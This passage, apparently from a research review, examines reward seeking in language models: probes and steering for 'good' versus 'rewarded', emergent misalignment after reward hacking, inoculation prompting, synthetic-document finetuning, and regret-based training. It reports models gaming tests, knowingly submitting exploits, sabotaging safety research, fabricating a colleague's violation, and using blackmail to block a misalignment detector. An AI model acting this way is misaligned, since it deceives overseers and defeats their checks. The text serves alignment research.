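Højmark and colleagues measured these models before and after that training. The average gap in favour of the grader on comprehensions and loops rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b at least seems to have learned a broader tendency to do what graders reward. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b took up reward hacking more strongly than Kimi K2.5. The smaller effect in Kimi K2.5 is harder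 to assess, because there is little reason to expect a Chinese model to act on what OpenAI's leadership wants.

### Safety training and the recognition of tests

None of the o3 checkpoints had been through safety training, so the 87% does not apply to the model that people used. According to OpenAI, misbehaviour on the task with the regulatory reports fell from 95.2% at the late checkpoint to 0.7% in the finished o3, and reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had stopped putting such thoughts into words. On an impossible programming task, the same kind of reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

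Safety training may not fully remove the tendency. A reader commenting on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the researchers' post about the study, pointed out that gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader even before anyone taught it to hack, although it had already been through safety training.

Training the beliefs into a model also only partly solves the problem of models recognising tests. The prompt no longer mentions a conflict, but a model might still notice that the task or one of its beliefs is artificial. The researchers searched about 80,000 runs for signs that a model doubted the planted beliefs, and found one. But a model could have doubts without expressing them, and one of the researchers wrote in the discussion of the post that invented documents may not work on more capable models. If a future model showed no gap, the reason might be either that it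 doesn't seek reward or that it didn't believe the documents.

### Reward for its own sake, or as a means?

Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues high scores for their own sake or as a means to another aim, such as avoiding retraining. Their method does not distinguish these two motives, which could lead to very different behaviour once high scores no longer served the other aim.

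It is somewhat unclear what the model was seeking. OpenAI found that the late checkpoint used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably, and sometimes did not distinguish training from evaluation. Its concept of the rewarded may therefore combine several things that usually occur together, such as the signal that changes its weights and the approval of its testers.

In the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, readers and researchers disagreed about the late checkpoint's motive. One reader argued that it must want something close to reward itself, because a model with a hidden long-term aim would not reveal its misbehaviour by following such obvious hints. One author replied that the model had not yet had any safety training, so it had little reason to think that revealing misbehaviour would have bad consequences for it. A model with either motive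 could therefore sensibly follow the hints openly.

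## What can be seen inside a network of a separation between good and rewarded?

Several motives can produce the same behaviour, and looking inside the network might help tell them apart. When a language model reads or writes a token (a word or part of a word), each of its layers produces a list of usually thousands of numbers, called activations. If the model distinguishes good work from rewarded work, that difference should show up somewhere in its activations.

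### Directions, probes and steering

The simplest way to look for a concept is to collect activations for two sets of texts, such as working and broken programs, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction $v$. For a new text with activations $h$, the number

$$\frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

measures how far the text lies along that direction. A probe is a simple classifier or direction of this sort, fitted to a network's activations to test what information they carry. Researchers check it on texts that they did not use to fit it.

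The direction will reflect anything that differed between the two sets. Suppose a network represents whether code works along direction $a$ and whether it passes the tests along direction $b$. If every working program in the sample passes and every broken one fails, the subtraction gives a multiple of $a+b$. The probe may then sort new programs of the same kind perfectly, but researchers can't tell from this which of the two properties it detects. To find out, they need conflict cases here too, such as broken programs that pass the tests.

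A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) reports a probe that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural with 93% accuracy, but a guess based only on the last word before the verb was 84.7% accurate. One safeguard is a control task, in which researchers give words random labels and measure how well the same kind of probe learns them. Even a probe that does much better on the real labels shows only that the information is present. A model could represent the fact that a test file has a bug without this affecting the code it writes.

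To find out whether a direction matters, researchers change it while the model is running. In steering, they add some of the direction to the activations, and in ablation they remove it. With $\hat v$ for the direction scaled to length 1, these are

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat v \qquad \text{and} \qquad h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the model's behaviour changes as predicted, and a random direction of the same length has no such effect, the direction probably has some influence on behaviour. Strong steering can also push activations to values that they never normally reach, so it is weaker evidence about what guides the model in ordinary use.

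### Does the model expect to succeed?

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that tracks "value" in the reinforcement learning sense of how well things are likely to turn out from here. They used 300 invented conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and the user answers each attempt with +1 or −1. A player that has discovered this rule might write "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The paragraph succeeds as soon as the dash appears. The researchers subtracted the average activations before that point from the average after it.

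They then tested the direction on 25 rules they had not used to compute it. Its AUROC was above 0.95, which means a random token from after the success scored higher than one from before it more than 95% of the time. Steering towards high value made the model more likely to say that its answer to a competition mathematics problem would be correct, and less likely to backtrack, for example by writing "Wait" and trying something else. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects.

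To test whether the value direction represents what the model wants, Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to choose one particular word, such as "accordion", from short lists. After training, the copies chose the word 88% of the time, up from 27%, but it scored highest on the value direction in only 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. That increase appeared only when the word was in the model's own answer. When the word was in the user's list, its score barely changed, and steering it upwards there did not make the model choose it more often. The researchers conclude that the direction tracks whether the model's own course is likely to succeed, not how desirable a thing is. A model partway through rewriting a test file might therefore score high because its plan was going well.

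The researchers found another direction that behaved more like liking. They computed it by comparing the paragraph that came after the first +1 with the paragraph that had earned it. The preferred word scored higher on this direction both in the user's list and in the answer. When the researchers steered a word upwards in the list, the untrained model chose it 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. Jiang and colleagues describe the direction as "a generic notion of how good something is", by which they mean how likely it is to earn the user's approval. Our question depends on the difference between being good and being likely to earn approval, but the game cannot separate the two because the user's +1 is its only standard of success. A version in which the user sometimes rewarded paragraphs that broke an openly stated rule could separate them.

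*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* suggests that reward can attach to an evaluation the model already has. The researchers trained several models in a maze whose symbols had no good or bad associations, then computed directions for rewarded and punished paths. The punishment direction aligned with negative emotion concepts, and steering models with it made them describe themselves negatively. The researchers argue that training used a representation the models already had of how well or badly things are going for the system, relative to its goals. This fits Armstrong's suspicion that reward might attach to existing concepts, although "going well for me" is a different concept from "good".

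### A few units that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network to predict from a model's activations whether the model would solve a problem. They could then discard more than 99% of the small network's inputs with little loss of accuracy. They call the remaining units, each a single number in the list of activations, value neurons.

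Setting the 1% of a layer's units chosen by this method to zero reduced the share of a set of mathematics problems that a Qwen model solved from 75.2% to 20.3%, on average across the four layers tested. When the researchers chose the units at random, the model solved 74.6%. In one layer, zeroing value neurons lowered scores on three reasoning benchmarks by 16 to 40 percentage points, but changed scores on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points.

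Other units tracked changes in the chance of success. If $V(s_t)$ is the chance of a correct answer after step $t$ of the model's reasoning, the change is

$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

where $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that discounts later success. With $\gamma = 1$, an insight that raises the chance from 30% to 80% gives +0.5. Xu and colleagues call these dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal when a reward is larger or smaller than expected. When they used these units to choose among four possible next steps, three models solved 72.3% of problems on average, against 67.3% for the best alternative method.

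Xu and colleagues say that the knock-out results are preliminary. A probe trained on different answers might select different units, and the selected units may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, whose removal could harm the model for other reasons. The value neurons also predicted success only modestly before the model began to answer, with an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. Most importantly, reward in this study meant a correct answer, so a unit that tracked either correctness or reward would appear to track both.

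### Preferences and human values

A direction that tracks what a model prefers would be closer to a value concept. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of tasks, gave each task a score based on the choices, and fitted a probe to predict the scores. They were looking for an evaluative representation, meaning one that encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context. For example, representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive.

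In the open model Gemma-3-27B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the scores of unseen tasks. Adding the direction to one task and subtracting it from the other raised the chance that the model chose the first task from about 1% to 99%. Harmful tasks had scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on the direction, but they scored 1.15 points higher when the model was told to play an evil character. A probe fitted to a separate model that encodes only what a text is about did not show this reversal.

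So this direction meets most of the definition of a value concept, since it ranks options as better or worse and influences choice. But the ranking depends on the character the model is playing, so the direction does not represent goodness itself. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports a related difficulty with traits such as assertiveness, which models encode differently under different personas. A probe for "rewarded" fitted to a helpful assistant might therefore miss the same concept in a model that had begun to behave like someone gaming an exam.

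Probes can also pick out particular human values. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for ten values, including equality, integrity and curiosity, in six open models, using only abstract descriptions of each value. The curiosity probe also responded to stories about curious people and to reasoning that favoured curious choices. Steering the models along the probes' directions changed their judgments about events and their decisions, but not how they interpreted the abstract descriptions. This is some evidence that one representation can serve both knowledge and action, although the probes depend on GPT-4o's concept of each value, because it wrote and labelled the descriptions.

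### Do models confuse different kinds of good?

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models confuse moral, grammatical and economic value, using an experiment similar to the one with steel and aluminium blocks. They wrote four versions of each of 17 sentences about good and bad actions, with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of the sentences' morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but for the open model Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, although the sentence has no grammatical errors.

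The confusion went mostly one way. Morality influenced the model's grammar ratings, but grammar did not influence its moral ratings, which matched people's almost exactly. The model could apply moral value separately and systematically, so by the tests that Smith and colleagues applied to children, this is not a single undifferentiated concept. It looks more like the influence of weight on judgments of density. When the researchers reversed each activation's position along the moral direction, the confusion disappeared, so the moral direction seems to have caused it. Closed models did not confuse morality with grammar, though some confused it with prices.

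These directions may reflect general approval more than their labels suggest. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) computed separate "stance" directions in 14 models from moral texts, texts about other norms, and plain descriptions. The moral and other normative directions had cosines of 0.72 to 0.94, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The descriptive direction had cosines of 0.62 to 0.88 with the others. A probe for "good" and a probe for "rewarded" might therefore overlap simply because people speak approvingly of both. However, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found distinct directions for different areas of morality, such as care and sanctity, with an average cosine of 0.22 to 0.26.

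### What would show the split directly?

A study of how "good" separates from "rewarded" would need probes for both concepts in the same model, fitted to cases where the two conflict. It would also need causal tests, and would have to repeat the probing and the tests at many checkpoints during training.

For programming, "good" could mean that the code works, and "rewarded" that it passes the tests used in training. Let $m_{11}$ be the model's average activations for programs that work and pass, $m_{10}$ for those that work but fail the tests, $m_{01}$ for those that pass without working, and $m_{00}$ for those that do neither. The two directions are then

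$$v_{\text{works}} = \tfrac12\,(m_{11} + m_{10} - m_{01} - m_{00})$$

$$v_{\text{passes}} = \tfrac12\,(m_{11} + m_{01} - m_{10} - m_{00})$$

Suppose the model has only one notion of success, which adds a direction $u$ to the activations for programs that work and pass, half as much on average for the conflict cases, and nothing for programs that do neither. Both formulas then give $u/2$, so the two directions are the same. If the model instead represents working by $a$ and passing by $b$, the formulas give $a$ and $b$. If the model came to separate working from passing during training, the angle between the two directions would grow.

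The angle would not show which concept governs the model's choices. For that, researchers would need to let the model write code itself and remove each direction in turn:

| State of the model | The two directions | Removing the "passes" direction |
|---|---|---|
| One concept of success | Nearly the same | Disrupts judgments of both working and passing |
| Two concepts, intended value governs | Different | Model still tries to write working code |
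| Two concepts, reward governs | Different | Model rewrites the tests less often |

Researchers could also change the model's beliefs about its grader, as in the experiments with contrasting documents, and check whether the activations along each direction change when its choices do.

No published study seems to do all of this, but Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) come closest in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They rewarded a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for passing an incomplete set of tests that it could exploit in three ways. A complete set, not used in training, measured whether the code worked. By the end, the model passed 86% of the incomplete set, but its score on the complete set had fallen from a peak of 49% to 12%.

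At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues asked the model about the same programs. It first got better at judging whether a program was correct, then at predicting whether the flawed tests would accept it, and then at explaining how to exploit the tests. All three improvements came before the model cheated frequently. They also computed a direction for each ability, and removing the directions together reduced cheating while mostly preserving the model's ability to write code.

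One of their examples looks a lot like a concept splitting. The model had to sort a list, and at training step 20 it did so honestly. At step 40 it submitted an object that compares as equal to whatever the tests expect, and judged this to be a correct solution. At step 80 it was unsure that this counted. At step 140 it said that the object did not solve the problem but would pass the tests, and submitted it. This is a single selected example, though, and at step 40 the model may have been making excuses rather than missing the distinction.

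The study falls short of the full design in several ways:

- It concerns correct code, which is a narrower idea than goodness.
- The researchers computed their directions at one checkpoint and used them for all the others. They could see each direction become more active, but not one early direction divide into two.
- Their collection of programs had no separate category for working code that the flawed tests reject, so it covered only one of the two kinds of conflict case.
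- The model had already learned from human text and code, and may have had both concepts before the experiment began.

### Following concepts through training

Crosscoders offer a way round the problem of fixed directions. A crosscoder is a small network that learns a single list of features, or recurring patterns, for several checkpoints together. If $x_c$ stands for the activations at checkpoint $c$, the crosscoder computes how active each feature is,

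$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c E_c\, x_c + b\Big)$$

and then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations as $\hat x_c = D_c f + b_c$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $E_c$, $D_c$, $b$ and $b_c$ are numbers that the crosscoder learns. Its training favours accurate rebuilding with few active features. Because each checkpoint has its own $D_c$, a feature can be strong at one checkpoint and absent from another while keeping its place in the list.

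In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study how three language models learned grammar. Early in training, one model had features for particular word fragments, such as "-ists". Later it had features for broader classes, such as plural nouns for people. New features kept appearing after its scores on the grammar tests had stopped improving.

In a model trained on many languages, concepts merged during training. After 6 billion tokens, the model had a feature for main verbs that responded only to English. Later, more of its important features were shared across several languages, especially those that use the Latin alphabet, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

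The same method could also reveal the reverse of merging, in which one concept splits into two. A feature that responded to all successful programs at early checkpoints would fade, while two others grew stronger, one for programs that work and one for programs that pass the tests. Researchers would still have to interpret each feature, and Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are partly subjective. They also found features from early checkpoints harder to interpret, which would make the original concept harder to identify.

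A new distinction may appear in a model's activations before it appears in its behaviour. In *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an early checkpoint of the model Pythia-1B preferred "is" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". When the researchers passed the same activations through the final model's output layer, the result favoured "are". The activations already contained the information needed, but the early output layer had not yet learned to express it. This happened very early in training on text, so the delay may be much shorter once developers begin to reward a model.

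In November 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced Concept Energy to measure when training acts on a concept. At each token, they calculate the change in the activations that would most reduce the model's prediction error. Concept Energy compares how much of this change lies along the concept's directions with how much would lie along random ones. If a concept takes up 1 of 1,000 dimensions but receives 0.8% of the change, that is eight times the 0.1% expected by chance, so the score is $\log_2 8 = 3$. They then subtract the score of a control task with random labels.

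One study followed 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of name, through the training of two Pythia models. Concept Energy first peaked before the probe's fastest improvement for 11 concepts in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. But half of the total Concept Energy had built up before that improvement for only four concepts in each model, so the order is less clear by this measure. For about 45% of the combinations of layer and concept, Concept Energy peaked more than once, so training could act on a concept again long after a probe could detect it.

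Wang and colleagues measured only the pressure from predicting text. The same calculation could be applied to the updates from reward training to see, perhaps before the model's behaviour changes, whether they act more on the direction for working code or the direction for passing tests. Wang and colleagues warn that a high score does not show that the model uses the concept, so the causal tests would still be necessary.

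## What happens to a model's values when training rewards the proxy against the intention?

In one of Beigi and colleagues' examples, a coding model knowingly submitted a program that would pass its tests without solving the problem. Such a model can already tell good work from rewarded work, and training reinforces choosing the rewarded kind. The model might learn to pursue reward in general, or it might learn to cheat on programming tasks and otherwise stay the same. More surprisingly, some researchers have found that the model can also start doing harmful things that were never rewarded.

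### From cheating on tests to framing a colleague

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 in models they had trained to write insecure code. On questions unrelated to programming, the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same effect from reward hacking, using reinforcement learning in programming environments that a model could exploit. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned the exploits went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. Ordinary safety training on conversations only partly reversed this. *Conditional misalignment*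 (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of the misalignment remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests contained wrong answers, so an honest solution would fail, and a prompt that described ways to pass without solving the problem. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating almost every time by the end. Its average score across ten measures of misalignment rose as it learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to. In one of these measures, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that it will gain influence if one more human manager breaks the rules, which gives it a reason to fabricate a violation.

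Training a model on examples of gaming can lead to wider misalignment even without reinforcement learning. Taylor and colleagues found this in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), where they trained models on written examples of an assistant gaming harmless tasks. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) note in *Inoculation Prompting* that very similar examples without the gaming did not have this effect.

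Training hadn't rewarded these models for framing a colleague, so we can't explain it just by saying that reward had become their governing concept. That explanation better fits the late o3 checkpoint, whose honesty Højmark and colleagues found to depend on what it believed the grader rewarded. More likely, these models had already learned from human text that people who cheat tend to be dishonest in other ways. Rewarding a model for something it represents as cheating could then strengthen all the character traits it associates with cheating. Of the four possible outcomes for a model that can rewrite its tests, this is closest to the one where the model is governed by something other than what is good or what is rewarded.

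Wider misalignment does not always appear. When researchers trained open models to exploit a varied set of programming environments, they found almost no misalignment beyond the cheating. Those models may have learned tricks without any change in character.

### The same act with permission

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user asked for it, for example to teach a class on security. These models seemed to behave normally afterwards. They had learned to write the same programs, but without betraying the user, who had asked for them.

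Developers use this difference deliberately in inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with mathematics questions whose answers were written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these normally learns both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals.

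They then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three sets of training data that cause emergent misalignment, including the one from *School of Reward Hacks*. It nearly eliminated the wider misalignment in all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as gaming tasks like those in training, and showed it even without the instruction.

In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the method to reduce the narrow behaviour itself. They trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programs that passed the one test shown and failed on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later cheated less and wrote more correct solutions than after ordinary training on the same data. Two of the four instructions they tried left it better at programming than before training, although every program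 in the training data was a cheat. It had apparently learned to write working Python and follow a request without adopting the cheating.

Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so changing the prompt was not enough by itself. Wichers and colleagues also found that the instructions that best brought out a behaviour before training tended to protect best against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions brought out any cheating before training. But small changes in wording could matter a great deal. To stop a model from agreeing with users' mistakes, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

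The method has also worked in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues report that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, Llama still learned to cheat when the prompt permitted it, but its misalignment scores were close to those of runs that never cheated. However, Jose and Stastny note that a 2026 replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. A benefit is hard to detect in models that show little wider misalignment anyway, so this result casts more doubt on how generally we can rely on the method than on the positive results.

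### Why would permission make a difference?

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which leaves training with less to change. A small model shows how this could work. Let $P$ be the probability of the unwanted behaviour, and suppose that

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b + u + I\,(e + c)$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the prompt contains an extra instruction and 0 otherwise. The model's original inclination is $b$, and $e$ is how much the instruction encourages the behaviour before training. Training can change $u$, a tendency to behave this way everywhere, and $c$, a tendency to do so when the instruction is present. Both start at zero.

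Suppose the behaviour originally occurs 1% of the time, and training raises this to 99% under the training prompt. When the instruction is present, training pushes $u$ and $c$ equally, so each accounts for half of the change.

| Instruction during training | Rate under that prompt before training | Total change needed | Rate afterwards with no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 9.2 | 99% |
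| Unrelated to the behaviour | 1% | 9.2 | 50% |
| Asks for the behaviour | 90% | 2.4 | 3% |

In the last row, the instruction already produces most of the behaviour, so the general tendency grows by only 1.2. In the middle row, the model has to learn the behaviour from scratch, and half of what it learns depends on an irrelevant phrase. Tan and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions gave no protection against emergent misalignment, which suggests that real models depend less on such phrases.

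The model must also have learned what the instruction means. Tan and colleagues taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals with the prompt "You are Bob." The prompt limited the model's learned tendency to answer in Spanish about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Alice" was less effective at limiting capitals, and the researchers could not explain why. Still, the Bob result shows that a phrase can have this effect because of what the model has learned about it.

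The formula covers a single behaviour, so it doesn't explain why cheating on tests should lead to framing a colleague. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that models learn from human text to associate reward hacking with misalignment, and that permission to hack interrupts this association. If so, what reward strengthens depends on how the model classifies its own act. When a model writes a program that games its tests, the same reward reinforces a willingness to cheat if the model classifies this as cheating, or a willingness to follow instructions if it classifies it as doing what the user asked.

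### Behaviour that a prompt can bring back

In the formula, putting the instruction back restores the behaviour to 99%, because training never removed the behaviour under that prompt. Real models have the same problem, even with prompts that only resemble the original. Dubiński and colleagues retested the models trained on insecure code requested for educational purposes. GPT-4.1 still gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class.

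The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model sometimes said its name was Hitler when a question used the format of those examples. Inoculating it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training nearly or completely stopped this in most runs when the model was tested without a system prompt. With the same instruction at test time, the model called itself Hitler almost every time. It also did so fairly often with the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has the opposite meaning but shares many of the same words. A model that fully understood the first instruction as permission should not treat a prohibition as permission too.

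Most of these experiments used answers written by another model or a person. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers to a trivia task, 11.6% of its later answers were misaligned when it was given the original instruction, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data helped reduce the figure from 18.4% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning works as a longer explanation of why the behaviour is acceptable. Anthropic's reinforcement learning uses both the model's own answers and written reasoning, which may be why the method does better there, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

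### Documents that made a model approve of cheating

Inoculation prompting requires control over the training prompts. Jose and Stastny asked whether a model could stay protected during training that nobody modifies. If a prompt that permits reward hacking prevents emergent misalignment, perhaps a lasting belief that reward hacking is acceptable would too.

To create that belief, the researchers used synthetic document finetuning. They generated about 56,000 documents, roughly 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find and fix flaws in their training environments. One document, written as a magazine article from 2035, retold the story of the boat that went in circles for points and concluded that the boat had become "the best kind of teacher". The researchers trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary ones, then put it through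 the same reinforcement learning as before.

The model had taken on the belief before that learning began, according to every direct measure. It described reward hacking more favourably than the original Llama did, including in tasks that raised the subject only indirectly. It mostly kept this view when the researchers told it in a prompt that its recent training had been false, asked it to criticise its own answers, or had another model argue against it for several turns. It also judged actual examples of cheating more favourably, whether the researchers presented them as its own work or as another model's.

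The belief did not prevent the model from becoming misaligned. After learning to cheat, the four runs with documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five ordinary runs that learned to cheat, without documents or permission, scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The document runs scored higher on average on all ten measures. Of the 126 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of four and five, the actual division gave the largest difference in averages, so $p = 1/126 \approx 0.008$, the lowest value possible with so few runs.

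However, the documents had already raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the increase came from one scenario, in which the model can use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that detects misalignment. The model's score there rose from about 0 to about 0.9. Jose and Stastny are not sure why, and they mention criticism that the scenario is unrealistic. Diluting the documents with more ordinary text did not help.

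Without that scenario, the original Llama and the model with documents started with similar misalignment scores, 0.265 and 0.298. Learning to cheat raised the original Llama's score by 0.033, to 0.298, and the other model's by 0.134, to 0.432. When the researchers closed the loopholes, the same kind of training raised the score of the model with documents only to 0.334. So most of its extra misalignment came from learning to cheat, and the difference between the two groups of cheating runs remained significant ($p = 0.016$). The model with documents also learned to cheat sooner, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because training has little left to change once a model cheats every time, and misalignment stayed flat from then on.

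### New associations and old ones

Jose and Stastny tested whether the documents had simply been too weak to influence later training. They used about 19,000 other documents, which claimed that AI systems that reward hack also tend to judge right and wrong by consequences alone. After Llama was trained on these documents and then learned to reward hack, it gave consequentialist reasons for its ethical judgments significantly more often. Neither step had this effect alone. The model had learned from the documents to link reward hacking with consequentialism, so learning to reward hack also changed its ethical reasoning.

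Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association that steers later learning, but have unpredictable effects when they must override an existing one. The amount of text may be part of the reason, since their documents came to hundreds of millions of tokens, while pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents may even have strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment.

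The documents may also have described a different act from the one that training rewarded. In the magazine article, good systems find loopholes and tell people about them, but training rewarded any solution that exploited a loophole, whether or not the model mentioned it. A model that had fully absorbed the article might reasonably rate silent exploitation as worse than it did before. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific exploits might have worked better. They also tested only one model and one environment. The distinction between old and new associations depends partly on how they are described, because the documents also had to create a new link between reward hacking and helpfulness.

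In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token with no prior meaning to avoid existing associations. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave for research purposes where this token appears, but remain well behaved elsewhere. They then trained the model to give risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in every prompt.

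| Model after training on risky advice | Risky advice | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No documents, same prompts | 49% | 41% |
| Documents about the token, tested without it | 21% | 17% |
| The same model, told it is in "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The documents more than halved both kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary use, but a familiar word close in meaning to the token undid most of the benefit. Documents saying that the token made an AI talk about baking also gave some protection, so part of the effect did not depend on permission. Risky advice was least common with 300 million tokens of documents and rose again with 1.8 billion, perhaps because the model learned the examples of bad behaviour better than the statement restricting them to one context. An ordinary inoculation prompt reduced risky advice more than the documents did, and wider misalignment about as much.

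This gives limited support to Jose and Stastny's distinction. A new association did influence what the model learned later, but O'Brien and colleagues also put the token in the training prompts, while Jose and Stastny's training prompts included no reminder of the documents.

### Does the old conception persist, as it does in people?

Llama's behaviour looks somewhat like what Shtulman found in adults, whose older intuitions persist after they accept a scientific theory and who respond more slowly when the two conflict. In both cases, answers given on reflection only partly show which ideas still influence behaviour.

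The evidence is different, though. Adults reveal the older idea when they answer quickly, whereas Llama's new opinion held up well under direct questioning and even argument. The older association appeared only in what the model learned from later rewards. A comparable study of people would teach them the theory, then give them new experiences and test whether they drew conclusions from the old idea or the new one.

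The two cases also differ in what persists. An adult who has learned about density has acquired a new distinction, but Llama could probably already distinguish passing a test from solving a problem. The documents were meant to change how it evaluated passing without solving. If an older idea survived, it was the connection between cheating and bad character, not a single concept covering both the good and the rewarded.

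Carey's daughter Eliza may be a closer comparison, because she agreed with her mother's explanation of why statues are not alive but understood it with the concept she already had. Llama may likewise have learned to agree that reward hacking is good while still classifying its own reward hacking as cheating. Jose and Stastny measured the model's statements and later behavior, so their results do not show how it represented reward hacking. The methods for looking inside a network could test this by checking whether cheating activates the same directions before and after the model reads the documents.

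## How could a separation in favour of the intended value be encouraged?

Teachers who helped children separate weight from density showed them cases where the two conflict and gave them a way to picture each quantity. AI developers can create similar conditions to help a model tell good work from rewarded work. Unlike the teachers, they must also get the model to act on that distinction by choosing good work.

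### Searching for the situations of greatest regret

Conflict cases are the obvious place to start, but developers may not know where to find them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes a training process that searches for them automatically. It uses regret, the gap between the best score that any agent could expect in a situation and the score this agent can expect. If $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, $\theta$ is the situation and $V$ is the expected score, the regret is

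$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner of 99% of mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner averages 0.99 points, so training that maximises the average can add at most 0.01 points. But the mouse's regret, which is the best possible score minus its own, is 1 in every maze where it misses the cheese. If a second program picks mazes to maximise this regret, it will pick those mazes until the mouse learns to look for cheese.

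The researchers prove a theorem about each kind of training, for scores between 0 and 1. An agent that ordinary training brings within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average score may still pursue the proxy everywhere if conflict cases make up no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of training. If training instead brings the agent's largest regret within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, the agent will score within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average on any mix of the same situations, even one made up entirely of conflict cases.

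They tested this in three simulated mazes. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in training, so a mouse could learn to gather keys for their own sake and then waste time on them when there were more keys than chests.

When mazes were chosen at random, conflict cases had to make up about 10% of training for agents to learn the right goal in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze with 1% conflict cases. The most advanced method, which also created new mazes by slightly changing high-regret ones, did well in all three even when conflict cases were as rare as one in 100,000.

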